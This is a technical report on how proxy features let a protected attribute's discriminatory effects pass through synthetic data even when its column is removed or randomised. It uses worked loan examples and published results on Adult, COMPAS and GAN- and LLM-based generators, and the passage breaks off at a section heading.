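# Proxy features in synthetic data: how a protected attribute's effects survive when its column is removed or randomised

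## What is a proxy, and what does a synthetic-data generator copy?

Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model produces to imitate real ones. Each row of a synthetic table describes a person who does not exist, and the columns hold the same kinds of information as the original, such as age, occupation, income and whether a bank approved a loan. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, report that hospitals, lending regulators and statistical agencies increasingly publish such tables in place of their sensitive records.

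If a bank discriminated against an ethnic group by approving fewer of its loan applications, a synthetic table that faithfully imitates the bank's records will contain the same pattern, and software trained on that table can repeat it. Deleting the column that records ethnicity, or filling it with random values, often does not prevent this, because other columns still predict ethnicity. These columns are called proxies.

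### Why institutions publish invented records

Institutions usually make synthetic data to protect privacy. A tax office, for example, cannot hand its files to outside researchers. *tidysynthesis* (2026), which introduces a software package for making synthetic data, presents it as another way to provide access to confidential information. The institution keeps the original records and lets people work with the synthetic table. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) makes the same case for statistical agencies that are not allowed to release records of individuals.

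Synthetic rows do not guarantee privacy. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) covers attacks that recover private facts about real people from synthetic records. A model that follows the real data more closely keeps more of its useful patterns but is more likely to disclose such facts, and *tidysynthesis* treats this trade-off between privacy and utility as unavoidable. According to *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis*, poor imitation can also bias results, especially for small subpopulations and rare categories.

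Synthetic data also lets publishers choose how the data are generated. As Golob and colleagues point out, this means a disparity that exists in the world need not exist in the released table.

### What a generator copies

A *generator* is a model that an institution fits to real records and then uses to produce artificial ones. Fitting means adjusting the model until combinations of values turn up in its output about as often as they do in the real data. Some generators count how often pairs of columns take each pair of values, add noise to the counts to protect privacy, and produce rows that match the noisy counts. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, one to turn random noise into rows and the other to tell those rows from real ones.

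In this report, S is the *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or race that decisions should not be based on. X is all the other features, and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for the positive result. A hat marks a generated value, so a synthetic table contains X̂, Ŷ and perhaps Ŝ.

Synthetic data can "match the distribution" of real data in different senses, depending on which columns you count together. Suppose 400 people apply for a loan, 200 from each of two ethnic groups, and the bank's file records only each applicant's group, part of town and application result.

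| Postcode area (X) | Loan (Y) | Group S = 1 | Group S = 0 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | approved | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| North | refused | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| South | approved | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| South | refused | 30 | 120 | 150 |

A *one-column histogram* counts how often each value appears in a single column. Here the histograms show 200 applicants from the north and 200 from the south, and 200 approvals and 200 refusals. A generator could reproduce them by putting 100 people in each of the four combinations of area and result. Its table would then show no link between where people live and whether they get a loan.

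The *marginal distribution of X and Y* is the right-hand column of the table. It keeps the link between area and result (150 approvals in the north, 50 in the south) and drops only the split by group. Statisticians call it marginal because they get it by summing the full table over S. It is still a joint distribution, since it covers every combination of the non-protected columns and the outcome.

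The *full joint distribution* is the eight counts in the two group columns. Only these counts show that group 1 lives mostly in the north and group 0 mostly in the south.

Golob and colleagues, like many specialists, also use "marginals" for counts of one or two columns at a time. Matching the marginal distribution of X and Y is a far stronger condition than matching those counts. The approach that Xu and Zhang (2018) call naive in *FairGAN* meets this stronger condition, because it keeps X and Y as they are in the real data and assigns the protected attribute at random. A *naive table* for the loan file would keep the right-hand column and assign each applicant's group by coin toss, or leave the group out.

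No generator achieves an exact match on wide tables, since most combinations of values across a dozen columns never occur in the real records. The better ones come close on what can be measured. Golob and colleagues compared ten generators on a standard table of US census records, scoring the mismatch over pairs of columns from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no overlap). Scores ranged from 0.047 to 0.895. They also trained classifiers, programs that predict the outcome from the features, on each synthetic table and tested them on real people's records. The best one reached an AUC of 0.846, against 0.863 for a classifier trained on the real records. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

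### Proxies

A *proxy* is a non-protected feature, or a combination of such features, that predicts the protected attribute. Postcode area is a proxy in the loan file. Guessing "group 1" for every northerner and "group 0" for every southerner is correct for 320 of the 400 applicants, whereas guessing without the postcode is correct about half the time.

Postcodes predict ethnicity wherever ethnic groups live in separate areas. Golob and colleagues use the chain from race to postcode to loan as their example of redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods. Occupation predicts sex because men and women tend to work in different jobs. Combinations of features are harder to spot, because inspecting the columns one by one would not reveal them. A brand of razor, a magazine and a vitamin supplement may each be weak evidence of the buyer's sex, but a year of such purchases is nearly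 conclusive.

Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the population, not on anybody's intentions. A postcode column that predicts ethnicity in a segregated city may be useless for that purpose in a mixed one. The usual measure of how well X predicts the protected attribute S is the balanced error rate, the average over the two groups of the error in guessing S. A proxy can also be relevant to the decision. Education, for example, can be both a qualification and a proxy, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from features of that kind. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sorted the columns of two public datasets into protected ones and "merit" ones, such as education and weekly working hours. Correcting the decisions that the protected columns had changed narrowed the disparity between groups but did not close it, because the merit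 columns were correlated with the protected attributes.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* occurs when the decision uses S, for example when the bank turns an applicant down because of ethnicity. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule that does not refer to S puts one group at a disadvantage, as when the bank turns down everyone from the south. The corresponding terms in US law are *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*.

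At the invented bank, approval rates differed between the groups overall but not within either area. The bank approved 75% of northerners and 25% of southerners in both groups, yet it approved 65% of group 1 and 35% of group 0 overall.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) traces the doctrine of disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that hired on test scores and school diplomas, both largely correlated with race. A disparate impact is not in itself illegal in the United States, since an employer may be able to justify it by business necessity. The paper ties disparate treatment to intention, but computer scientists tend to use the term more mechanically. Xu and Zhang, for example, use it for any discriminatory outcome that comes from explicit use of the protected attribute.

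### Measuring the difference between groups

*Demographic parity* holds when groups receive the positive outcome at equal rates. The bank approved 130 of 200 applicants in group 1 (0.65) and 70 of 200 in group 0 (0.35), so parity fails. Because the condition concerns only rates, a bank could satisfy it while approving the wrong people in both groups.

When a synthetic table stands between the real records and the decision, there are two places to look for a departure from parity. The *table gap* is the difference in the rate of positive outcomes recorded in the synthetic table:

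P(Ŷ = 1 | Ŝ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Ŝ = 0)

In a naive version of the loan file, coin tosses would put about 100 approvals in each group of 200, so the difference in approval rates would be about 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

The *real-population gap* is the difference in the rate of positive decisions when a classifier h, trained on the synthetic table, judges real people:

P(h(X) = 1 | S = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | S = 0)

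Golob and colleagues illustrate the gap with a classifier that predicts a high income for 50% of real men and 17% of real women, a difference of 0.33. They report the absolute value of the gap, or the largest absolute value if there are several protected attributes. Because the gap is calculated on real people, a generator cannot get a good score just by producing a fairer synthetic population.

US practice in employment cases favours a ratio over a difference. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a selection process comes under suspicion if one group's rate is below 80% of the rate of the most successful group. For the bank the ratio is 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54, well below the threshold. Ratios and differences can rank the same cases in opposite orders. Selection rates of 4% and 8% differ by 0.04, but their ratio is 0.50, which fails the rule. Rates of 80% and 95% differ by 0.15, but their ratio is 0.84,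 which passes.

The rule is part of the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The rule's official standing is in doubt because the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Researchers still use the ratio as a benchmark.

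### Adult and COMPAS

Research on this subject often uses two public datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, searched several hundred articles on fairness in machine learning and found that 118 used Adult and 81 used COMPAS, more than any other dataset.

Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey. The official page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 people and 14 features, among them age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours, race and sex. The outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The family relationship column is a proxy for sex because its values include "husband" and "wife", so deleting the sex column does not hide the sex of people with those values.

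*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) reports that 9,918 of 32,650 men (30.4%) and 1,769 of 16,192 women (10.9%) earn above the threshold, a difference of 0.195 and a ratio of 0.36. The difference by race is smaller: Barach puts the rates at 25.4% for white people and 15.3% for everyone else. Published figures vary slightly, partly because researchers clean the data differently; *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) mentions a version with 45,222 rows. A generator that copies the data accurately also copies the disparity. Xu and Zhang measured a difference between the sexes of 0.1989 in the real table and 0.1798 in the output of an ordinary GAN, which they fitted to all the columns with no fairness constraint.

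COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built the COMPAS dataset to audit the score for racial bias, matching the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. The main file has 7,214 rows and, as *Predicting Crime* records, 53 columns. Researchers typically keep a handful: age, sex, race, number of previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. The outcome is a new arrest within two years. Police re-arrested 1,901 of 3,696 Black defendants (51.4%) and 966 of 2,454 white defendants (39.4%), calculated from the tables in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

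Re-arrest is the unfavourable outcome, so a ratio in the style of the four-fifths rule has to compare the shares of people who were not re-arrested. Those shares are 48.6% and 60.6%, which give a ratio of 0.801, just above the 0.8 threshold. ProPublica also analysed a filtered sample of 6,172 defendants, for which Barach reports re-arrest rates of 52.3% and 39.1% in the two racial groups. With this filter, the same data give a ratio of 0.78, below the threshold.

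Both datasets have serious critics. Fabris and colleagues object that predicting whether somebody earned $50,000 in 1994 is a contrived task. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues show that the threshold distorts the results because it sits at the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so a classifier can be right about nearly nine women in ten by predicting a low income for all of them. When they moved the threshold, both the size of the fairness violations and the effectiveness of the remedies changed. COMPAS records re-arrest, not reoffending, and re-arrest depends on where and whom the police choose to arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) adds that a processing error left a disproportionate share of reoffenders in the two-year files. A method that equalises rates on these data therefore does so only for arrests in one Florida county, and Fabris and colleagues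 advise scepticism towards any larger claim.

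## Why does a table that copies everything except the protected attribute still pass on its effects?

A classifier trained without S can learn only how the outcome varies with the other features. A naive table preserves that relationship, so removing or altering the S column doesn't change what the classifier learns. But real people's features depend on S, so the groups get different scores when a lender applies the classifier to real applicants.

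### What a classifier learns from a naive table

Suppose a lender trains a classifier on a synthetic table and leaves ethnicity out of the inputs, as lenders usually do. The classifier works from X alone. Training adjusts it until its score for an applicant with features x is close to the share of approvals among all the records with those features:

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

This share depends only on how many records have features x and how many of those were approved. Both counts come from the marginal distribution of X and Y, which a naive table copies from the real data. So r(x) is the same whether the publisher deletes the S column, fills it by coin toss or leaves the true values in place.

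Giving the classifier the random column Ŝ as an extra input would not help either. Among records with the same x, approvals are equally common at Ŝ = 1 and Ŝ = 0, so the best prediction ignores Ŝ. Training on a perfect naive table therefore amounts to training on the real records with the S column deleted, which computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*.

Now let the lender score real people. The average score of a group is the score for each x, weighted by how common x is in that group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the real-population gap in average scores:

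Σₓ r(x) [P(x | S = 1) − P(x | S = 0)]

The score r(x) comes from the table, and the bracket comes from the real population. Randomising a column in the table changes neither.

If the lender tests the classifier on synthetic rows instead, the bracket becomes P(x | Ŝ = 1) − P(x | Ŝ = 0). Random assignment makes this zero for every x, so the two synthetic groups get the same average score whatever the classifier has learned. The table gap is zero for the same reason. Both checks would find no gap for any naive table, even one derived from the records of a heavily discriminating bank.

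### A bank that ignores postcodes

The bank in the loan file approved people by area and ignored their ethnic group. In a second example, the bank's staff go by ethnic group and ignore where people live. The bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group. In postcode A live 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and everyone else lives in postcode B. The staff approve 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, whatever the postcode.

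| Postcode | Loan | Real, S = 1 | Real, S = 0 | Both groups | Naive, Ŝ = 1 | Naive, Ŝ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approved | 280 | 30 | 310 | 155 | 155 |
| A | refused | 120 | 70 | 190 | 95 | 95 |
| B | approved | 70 | 120 | 190 | 95 | 95 |
| B | refused | 30 | 280 | 310 | 155 | 155 |

The real approval rates differ by 0.40, and the table gap is zero.

A classifier that sees only the postcode learns a score of 310/500 = 0.62 for A and 190/500 = 0.38 for B, whether it is trained on the real or the naive records. Real members of group 1 get an average score of 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.572, and real members of group 0 get 0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.428. The gap is 0.144.

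If a lender turns the scores into decisions by approving everyone above 0.5, it approves everybody in A and nobody in B. It therefore approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a gap of 0.60, compared with 0.40 in the staff's decisions. The bank still makes 500 loans, but 400 of them now go to group 1, up from 350. The gap grows because the cut-off turns a score of 0.62 into certain approval and a score of 0.38 into certain refusal. A cut-off above 0.62 or below 0.38 would give everybody the same answer and remove the gap, so the size of the gap depends on the lender's rule as well as on the table.

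A test on synthetic rows would not alert the lender. The rule matches the recorded decision in 620 cases out of 1,000, compared with 500 for a rule that refuses everyone, and it approves half of each synthetic group.

Leaving out the S column narrows the gap between the groups. A classifier with access to the true group would score everyone in group 1 at 0.70 and everyone in group 0 at 0.30, regardless of postcode, so a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all of group 1 and none of group 0. Without the column, the gap in average scores falls from 0.40 to 0.144 and the gap in approval rates from 1.00 to 0.60. Leaving it out also changes who is approved within each group. The staff had approved 70 of the 100 members of group 1 who live in B, but the classifier trained without S refuses all 100. It approves all 100 members of group 0 who live in A, where the staff had approved 30.

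### Omitted-variable bias

The classifier relies only on postcode, which had no influence on this bank's staff. Statisticians call this error *omitted-variable bias*. When a model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, it attributes part of that variable's effect to the variables that correlate with it.

How much each value of x takes on follows from elementary probability. Write p₁(x) and p₀(x) for the approval rates of group 1 and group 0 among people with features x, and q(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x) for the share of those people who belong to group 1. Then

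r(x) = p₀(x) + q(x) [p₁(x) − p₀(x)]

The score for people with features x is group 0's approval rate plus group 1's advantage multiplied by the share of those people who belong to group 1. The score is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.62 in postcode A and 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.38 in postcode B.

Textbooks usually state this result for linear regression. If a regression leaves out S, the coefficient of X equals X's own effect plus the effect of S times the slope of S on X. For the bank, that is 0 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, the difference between the two postcode scores.

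One can also calculate what fraction of the original discrimination gets through. Let π be the share of group 1 in the population. The gap in average scores equals

Cov(r(X), q(X)) / [π(1 − π)]

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The gap disappears only if the scores for the outcome are uncorrelated with the probabilities of belonging to group 1. In the simple case where the bank favours group 1 by the same amount d at every x, and X has no effect of its own, the gap reduces to d × R, with R = Var(q(X)) / [π(1 − π)]. R is the proportion of the variance in S that X explains. It runs from 0, when X carries no information about the group, to 1, when X identifies the group exactly. For the bank, R = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.144.

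Adding a column to X can never lower R, so in this simple case a wide table passes on at least as much of the discrimination as a narrow one drawn from the same records. A column that identified the group exactly would restore the full 0.40, even if the publisher had deleted the "ethnicity" column.

Rules often bar models that set prices or eligibility from using race, gender or age, but leave open whether they may use correlated variables such as zip codes and credit scores. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that eliminates the proxy effects and, they argue, preserves more predictive accuracy than banning the correlated variables.

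Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, draw the corresponding distinction for criminal justice. A model has a *direct effect* of race if it uses race as an input, and a *proxy effect* if it uses correlates of race. All the commonly used algorithms they surveyed leave out race, and many also leave out correlates such as education and employment. They argue that leaving out every correlate is unlikely to work, because nearly all the inputs correlate with race. Using pretrial data from New York City, they found that nearly all the commonly used algorithms had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants.

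With the true S column, an analyst can separate the effect of a proxy from the effect of S. Within group 1, for example, the bank's staff approved 70% of applicants in both A and B, so postcode made no difference. A naive table rules out this comparison. Within either value of Ŝ, the approval rate is 62% in A and 38% in B, so the analyst would conclude that postcode influenced the staff's decisions. By randomising the column, the publisher hides the discrimination and prevents the analyst from measuring it.

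Different histories can produce the same naive table. A bank that approved 62% of applicants from postcode A and 38% from postcode B, regardless of ethnic group, would produce the same marginal distribution, but its original decisions would differ between the groups by 0.144, not 0.40. The table also doesn't determine how the classifier will treat the two groups, because that depends on where it is used. In a city where both groups are split between the postcodes in the same proportions, the classifier would give them the same average score.

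van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, which introduces a generator of that name, build this dependence on the population into their definition of fairness. A distribution is fair with respect to a given population if the best possible predictor trained on that distribution satisfies the chosen fairness condition when applied to the population. If the population is the synthetic one itself, they point out, any dataset can pass, since random values of the protected attribute are enough. They regard that case as uninteresting and take the original, unfair population as the default.

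In the *Supplementary Material for "DECAF"* (2021), the same researchers discuss redlining, where race affects postcode and postcode affects the loan decision. If race also directly influences the decision, hiding it makes matters worse, because race becomes a hidden common cause of postcode and loan and adds a further correlation between them. The loan file is an example of the chain alone, and the bank that ignores postcodes is an example of the hidden common cause alone, but real records can contain both.

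### Two generators that produce naive tables

Xu and Zhang demonstrated the effect with two GANs that they built as deliberately inadequate baselines for their own method, FairGAN. A GAN has a generator, G, and a discriminator, D, which estimates the probability that a row is real.

NaïveFairGAN-I is an ordinary GAN fitted to X and Y without S. Its discriminator maximises

E_real[log D(x, y)] + E_synthetic[log(1 − D(x, y))]

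and its generator tries to make the same quantity small. E stands for the average over real or synthetic rows. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator's loss is a constant plus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when its rows follow the real marginal distribution of X and Y. Afterwards the program assigns the protected attribute at random, in the same proportions as in the real data.

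NaïveFairGAN-II takes the protected attribute into account during training. The program tells the generator which group to produce a row for, and there are two discriminators. D₁ separates real rows from synthetic ones without seeing the group. D₂ looks only at synthetic rows and tries to work out which group each one was made for, by maximising

E_synthetic, S=1[log D₂(x, y)] + E_synthetic, S=0[log(1 − D₂(x, y))]

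The generator has to defeat both. To defeat D₂ it must give the two groups the same distribution, P_G(x, y | S = 1) = P_G(x, y | S = 0), where P_G is the distribution of generated rows. To defeat D₁, the two generated distributions must add up to the same total as the two real ones. Only one solution meets both conditions: each generated group follows the average of the two real groups,

[P(x, y | S = 1) + P(x, y | S = 0)] / 2

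When the groups are equally large, this average is the real marginal distribution. The generator has made the groups identical by shuffling rows between them, leaving the features as they were. It can do this because D₁ is not given each row's group, so the generator is not penalised for giving a synthetic "woman" a man's typical features.

The objective, as Xu and Zhang write it, weights each group equally regardless of size, so the match with the marginal distribution is not exact when one group is larger. This made little practical difference on Adult, where about two-thirds of the people are men. They measured a Euclidean distance between the real and synthetic distributions of X and Y of 0.0226 for NaïveFairGAN-I and 0.0227 for NaïveFairGAN-II.

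They illustrated the problem with an artificial dataset that has one feature, x. Its values follow a bell curve centred on 1 in group 1 and on 3 in group 0. The curves barely overlap, so guessing the group by whether x is below or above 2 would be right more than nine times in ten. The two groups together form a curve with two humps. Both naive generators reproduced the two humps within each group, so synthetic members of group 1 were as likely to have a value near 3 as near 1. In the synthetic data, x no longer indicates the group. But values near 1 remain, and almost every real person with such a value belongs to group 1. A classifier that learned from these data to favour low values would therefore favour real members of group 1.

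Xu and Zhang treated sex as the protected attribute in the Adult dataset and drew five synthetic tables from each generator. The table gaps averaged 0.0025 for NaïveFairGAN-I and 0.0062 for NaïveFairGAN-II, compared with 0.1989 in the real data. By that measure, both generators removed nearly all the disparity.

They then trained a decision tree and two support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary, straight in one and curved in the other. None of these classifiers received sex as an input. The table shows the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions, first for classifiers that Xu and Zhang trained and tested on real records, then for classifiers trained on the naive tables and tested on synthetic and on real records.

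| Classifier | Real data throughout | I, synthetic test | I, real test | II, synthetic test | II, real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.178 | 0.0018 | 0.158 | 0.0073 | 0.158 |
| Curved SVM | 0.179 | 0.0018 | 0.160 | 0.0074 | 0.160 |
| Decision tree | 0.155 | 0.0015 | 0.151 | 0.0115 | 0.159 |

The gap almost disappears on synthetic test data, as the derivation predicts. On real people, it returns to 89% of its original size for the linear classifier, and for the decision tree trained on NaïveFairGAN-II's tables it is slightly larger than with real training data. Xu and Zhang say that only the test on real people matters in practice, because that is where the classifier would be used.

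An ordinary GAN fitted to all the columns, including sex, provides a baseline for the effect of randomising sex. Linear classifiers trained on its tables had a gap of 0.171 on real people. Randomising sex therefore reduced the gap by at most 0.013, and some of that may be due to differences in how well the generators copied the data. The naive tables were good enough to be useful, since linear classifiers trained on them classified 83.4% and 83.6% of real people correctly, against 84.7% for those trained on real data.

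The experiment covers one dataset and one protected attribute, and its GANs date from 2018. Its results are still useful evidence because they closely agree with an argument that does not depend on the generator.

### Removing the column before fitting

Van Breugel and colleagues tried the more direct remedy of deleting the protected column from the real data before fitting the generator. Their supplement reports the results for Adult, where the protected attribute is sex, and for Credit Approval, a small dataset of credit applications, where it is ethnicity. For each, they trained a neural network on the synthetic table and measured how much its decisions on real records differed between groups.

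The credit experiment resembles the bank that ignores postcodes. The researchers introduced the discrimination themselves by changing approvals to refusals for some members of one ethnic group, chosen at random without regard to any other feature. They compared an ordinary GAN with two variants: WGAN, which uses a different loss to make training more stable, and ADSGAN, which adds a privacy constraint.

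| Data and generator | Gap, column kept | Gap, column removed | AUC, column kept | AUC, column removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GAN | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.743 | 0.727 |
| Credit, WGAN | 0.520 | 0.406 | 0.698 | 0.814 |
| Credit, ADSGAN | 0.506 | 0.413 | 0.708 | 0.827 |
| Adult, GAN | 0.089 | 0.120 | 0.567 | 0.612 |
| Adult, WGAN-GP | 0.189 | 0.078 | 0.798 | 0.739 |
| Adult, DECAF | 0.198 | 0.044 | 0.781 | 0.769 |

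On the credit data, about four-fifths of the gap survived the removal of the ethnicity column for WGAN and ADSGAN. The plain GAN's gap halved, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.196 around a mean of 0.203) that the halving means little. Removing the column considerably improved the predictions for WGAN and ADSGAN. The researchers scored them against the genuine approvals, from before they tampered with the data, so a classifier that no longer used ethnicity directly made fewer mistakes about the people the tampering had harmed. All these figures are rough because the dataset has only 379 records.

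The Adult results fit the theory less well. A table that copied X and Y faithfully should have produced a gap similar to the one Xu and Zhang found, around 0.16. Instead, removing the sex column cut the gap from 0.189 to 0.078 for WGAN-GP and from 0.198 to 0.044 for DECAF with its fairness mechanism switched off. Part of the fall occurred because the neural network could no longer use sex as an input, which removed the direct effect of sex. That cannot explain the whole fall, because Xu and Zhang's classifiers never had sex as an input and still showed a large gap.

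Imperfect copying is the likelier explanation for the remainder. WGAN-GP's AUC fell by 0.059 when the column was removed, which suggests that its table had lost some of the relationship between the features and income. DECAF generates each column from its causes in a diagram that the user supplies. In the diagram for Adult, sex is upstream of several columns, including occupation, education, marital status and family relationship. Deleting sex removes a common cause of these columns, so the generator may no longer reproduce the links among them. In neither case would the result be a naive table in the strict sense. The plain GAN's gap rose from 0.089 to 0.120 after removal, but its AUC was close to 0.5, so it had learned too little for the comparison to be informative.

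Deleting a column can thus reduce the real-population gap by accident, when the generator copies the remaining columns badly. The formula for the gap covers this case too, once the score r(x) is replaced by the score that the synthetic table actually supports:

Σₓ P(Ŷ = 1 | X̂ = x) [P(x | S = 1) − P(x | S = 0)]

A publisher cannot count on such errors, since a better generator would remove them and bring the gap back.

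### Strong and weak proxies

If omitted-variable bias is the right explanation, the effect of S should pass through strongly where the other features predict S well, and weakly where they do not. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real datasets, without a generator. Its results also apply to a perfect naive table, because training on one is equivalent to training on real records without S.

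They changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes in the training data to negative. As in the credit experiment, the change depended on the group and not on any feature in X. They then trained classifiers on X alone and tested them on unaltered records. They measured the difference between the groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with an actually positive outcome whom the classifier predicts to be positive. They also trained a classifier to predict S from X and recorded its AUC.

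| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for predicting S | Difference, no labels changed | Difference, 20% changed | Difference, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
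| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Where X predicts S almost perfectly, the classifiers reproduced the injected discrimination almost as if they had seen S. On COMPAS and Folktables, a collection of newer US census data, the injected discrimination had no statistically significant effect, even when the researchers had changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group.

In the datasets with weak proxies (Folktables, COMPAS and German credit), the discrimination spread to both groups. The classifier could not tell them apart, so the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as well. The same thing happens on a smaller scale at the bank that ignores postcodes, where group 1's average score drops from 0.70 to 0.572 once the group column is removed.

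Ccecon and colleagues also removed features from Adult one at a time, starting with the one that correlated most with gender. The injected bias affected the classifier less with each removal. This supports the causal reading, because the dataset and the bias stayed the same and only the strength of the proxies changed. It does not show that removing proxies is a good remedy in general, since the features that predict gender on Adult also predict income.

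The family relationship column therefore makes Adult a severe test. Xu and Zhang's experiment would probably show a smaller gap on real people with a dataset that has weaker proxies.

### Newer generators and language models

Generators have improved a great deal since 2018, but copying the real data more closely does not remove the protected attribute's effects. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) separate the disparity that a generator adds from the disparity that it inherits. They ask how much usefulness each group loses when synthetic data replaces real data, and they count a generator as fair if the loss is the same for every group. A perfect copy meets this standard because no group loses anything, but a classifier trained on it can still be unfair. Andrey and colleagues say that anyone who wants demographic parity should choose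 a suitable learning algorithm to train the classifier.

Their analysis also shows how an imperfect generator can add a disparity of its own. The model may be too simple for the relationships in one group but adequate for another. Estimates for a small group are less accurate because it supplies fewer records. Privacy noise is usually larger relative to a small group's counts, though it can widen or narrow the disparity depending on the method. On real data, these errors may reinforce the inherited effect or partly offset it.

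Golob and colleagues provide the broadest recent measurements on real people. Before applying any fairness mechanism, they averaged the gaps within each of four families of generators, excluding runs whose classifiers had learned too little to be informative. The averages ranged from 0.159 to 0.210 on Adult and from 0.218 to 0.338 on COMPAS. The highest COMPAS average came from TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables that also gave the most accurate classifiers in the study. These tables keep the protected column, so the experiment does not replicate the one with NaïveFairGAN. However, cutting only the direct link from S to Y left the Adult gap almost unchanged for most families.

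Language models can also write synthetic tables, either after further training on real records or from a few example rows in a prompt. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tests the second method with four open models. Each model saw between 20 and 100 example records and wrote 5,000 new ones per setting. The researchers altered some of the examples to disadvantage one group, then measured the disparity in the resulting table and in classifiers trained on that table and tested on real data. The bias passed from the examples into both. Instructions and corrected examples in the prompt reduced the disparity, but no single defence controlled every measure of fairness without making the data somewhat less useful. When the researchers had tied the injected bias to other features, those correlations persisted even where the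 defence enforced equal outcome rates between the groups. As in a naive table, equal rates in the Y column do not stop the features from carrying the group's effect.

Recasens and colleagues describe a table generated by a language model as a blend of what the model learned in its original training and what the examples in the prompt show. The relationship between features and outcome may therefore come partly from text unrelated to the institution's records, and deleting the protected column from the examples would not remove that part. If the model has learned from its training text that people in certain occupations or districts get fewer loans, it can write that pattern into the table without ever having seen an ethnicity column.

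Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, fine-tuned distil-GPT2, a small language model, on German credit records and used it to generate synthetic tables. With purely synthetic training data, the difference between men and women in positive predictions was 0.099 in repeated tests on synthetic rows and 0.026 on real ones, the opposite of the pattern on Adult. This is weak evidence against the mechanism because the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women but kept the true relationship between sex and the other columns, so their tables were not naive. The real test set was also a single sample of 20% of a small dataset, and the synthetic result had a standard deviation of 0.053.

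None of these newer experiments randomises or deletes the protected column and then tests on real people, as Xu and Zhang did. Fairness often goes untested in the wider field too. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), only two of seven representative methods for generating tables were evaluated for fairness in their experiments.

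## How can one test whether a table still reveals the protected attribute?

A naive table passes on the effects of S because the other features, X, predict S, so an auditor can test a table by training a classifier to guess S from X and measuring how often it is wrong. Feldman and colleagues designed this test for cases where outsiders cannot inspect a company's decision-making algorithm. If nothing in X distinguishes the groups, no algorithm that works from X alone can treat them differently.

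### The balanced error rate

If f(X) is the guess, the balanced error rate is

BER = ½ [P(f(X) = 0 | S = 1) + P(f(X) = 1 | S = 0)]

It equals 0 if the features identify everybody's group and 0.5 if the guess is no better than chance.

Accuracy can mislead when one group is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the population, and 80% of its members live in postcode A, compared with 20% of group 0. Group 0 still outnumbers group 1 in A, by 18% of the population to 8%, so the most accurate guess is "group 0" for everybody. That guess is right 90% of the time without using the postcode, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the postcode reveals nothing. Guessing "group 1" for everybody in A and "group 0" for everybody else is right only 80% of the time, but its balanced error rate (BER), the average of the two groups' error rates, is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the guess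 that ignores the postcode.

The same problem can affect a test that privacy researchers call attribute inference. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* scores that test by how much better the guesses are than always guessing the most common value. In this example, an accuracy-based score would be zero.

### The largest gap a classifier can produce

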